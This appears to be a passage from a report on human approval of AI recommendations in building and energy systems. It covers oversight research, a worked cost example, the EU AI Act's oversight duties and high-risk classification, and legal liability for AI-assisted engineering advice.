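Ben Green (2022) made a broader case against relying on approvers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that, by promising human oversight, the policies make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm and shift responsibility from those who chose it to the staff who operate it.

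The earlier control-sequence example, in which 20% of the advice was wrong, shows how this could happen in a building. Suppose an approver catches 30% of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice. Approval then prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × €3,000 = €180 per recommendation and gives up 0.8 × 0.05 × €1,000 = €40 of benefit. The owner gains €140 per recommendation, less the cost of the approver's time, although 14 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and still go ahead.

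If the owner instead chooses a cheaper model that is wrong 30% of the time, reasoning that someone will check its advice anyway, the same approver lets 21 wrong recommendations per 100 through. The better model would have produced 20 with no approver at all. Approval is worth having in this example, but it does harm if the owner treats it as a substitute for a good model.

Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Officials often cannot find out beforehand whether they or the algorithm is right. A technician can measure the air temperature on both sides of a heating coil, so human oversight could work better for faults in buildings than for the decisions Green studied, provided that someone takes the measurement. A retrofit whose savings lie ten years ahead is more like Green's cases.

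In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that effective oversight requires overseers to have the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. This answers the claim that oversight is hopeless in principle, but it doesn't show how often overseers in workplaces meet all four conditions.

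Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this justification. A building owner could adopt the requirement for evidence without much difficulty. For example, the owner could mix 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal ones over several months, with the software set to block them from reaching the equipment. If the approver catches 18, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The estimate is imprecise, but the test would reveal an approver who accepts everything.

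### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

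Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares both articles with the five conditions for a useful approver.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned directly, though "support" could include it |
| Competence | Competence and training, and a design that lets people understand the system |
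| Independent evidence | Ability to interpret the output, but no explicit duty to provide evidence from another source |
| Authority | Authority to oversee, and the ability to disregard, reverse or stop |
| Incentive | Not mentioned; people must be able to remain aware of automation bias |

The awareness requirement is modest, since a supplier could warn users about automation bias on every screen without making them any better at catching errors. In the earlier trial, wrong recommendations lowered the scores even of physicians trained in AI. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it works.

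### Which heating and electricity systems count

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, the list covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction gives monitoring water pressure as an example.

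Software that shuts a valve in a district heating network when the pressure becomes dangerous would therefore probably count, as would AI that protects an electricity grid from dangerous overloads. A chatbot that advises an office manager to raise a supply-air setpoint probably would not, because it performs no safety function and the office does not supply heating to the public. A forecast of next month's electricity bill would be even less likely to count.

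The Act has no general category for buildings, and an AI system's classification depends on what it is for. Zech and colleagues write that the Act classifies AI for buildings as low-risk, which is a fair description of most comfort control. AI can also be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that requires an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as those on gas appliances and lifts. An AI burner control could fall under these rules even in an ordinary office.

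Under Article 25, a deployer that turns a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. For example, an energy company that connected an ordinary chatbot to the pressure protection of its heating network might have to meet the design requirements in Article 14, as well as choose competent staff.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, which include heating and electricity supply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Anyone planning around these dates should confirm them in the EU's Official Journal.

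### Who answers for the result

Users of an advisory tool still have legal duties even if the tool falls outside the high-risk rules. Zech and colleagues describe facility managers as legally responsible for safety and comfort, and conclude that these managers need to understand a system's decisions and be able to explain its failures to tenants or regulators. The extent of that responsibility depends on the country, the contract and the kind of harm.

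In English law, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies a term in business contracts for services that the supplier, such as a consultant or contractor, will use reasonable care and skill. It makes no exception for work drafted with a language model. If a consultant recommends a heat pump based on a floor area the model made up, the client could argue that a reasonably careful consultant would have checked the figure against the drawings.

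The software's supplier may be liable too, but owners should not rely on this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury and some damage to property, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If bad advice led to a burst coil, a resident whose furniture was ruined might have a claim under the directive. A company whose office flooded, or an owner who only paid a higher energy bill, would have to rely on a contract, insurance or other law.

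Engineers who sign designs have a more specific duty. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids them to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans "not prepared under their direction and control". The code is a professional standard rather than a statute, but state licensing rules contain similar limits. An engineer who sets the assumptions for a model-written control sequence, checks the calculations and tests the result can reasonably claim to have directed the work. An engineer who receives a finished sequence and signs it because it reads well would find that harder to claim, even if the sequence is correct.
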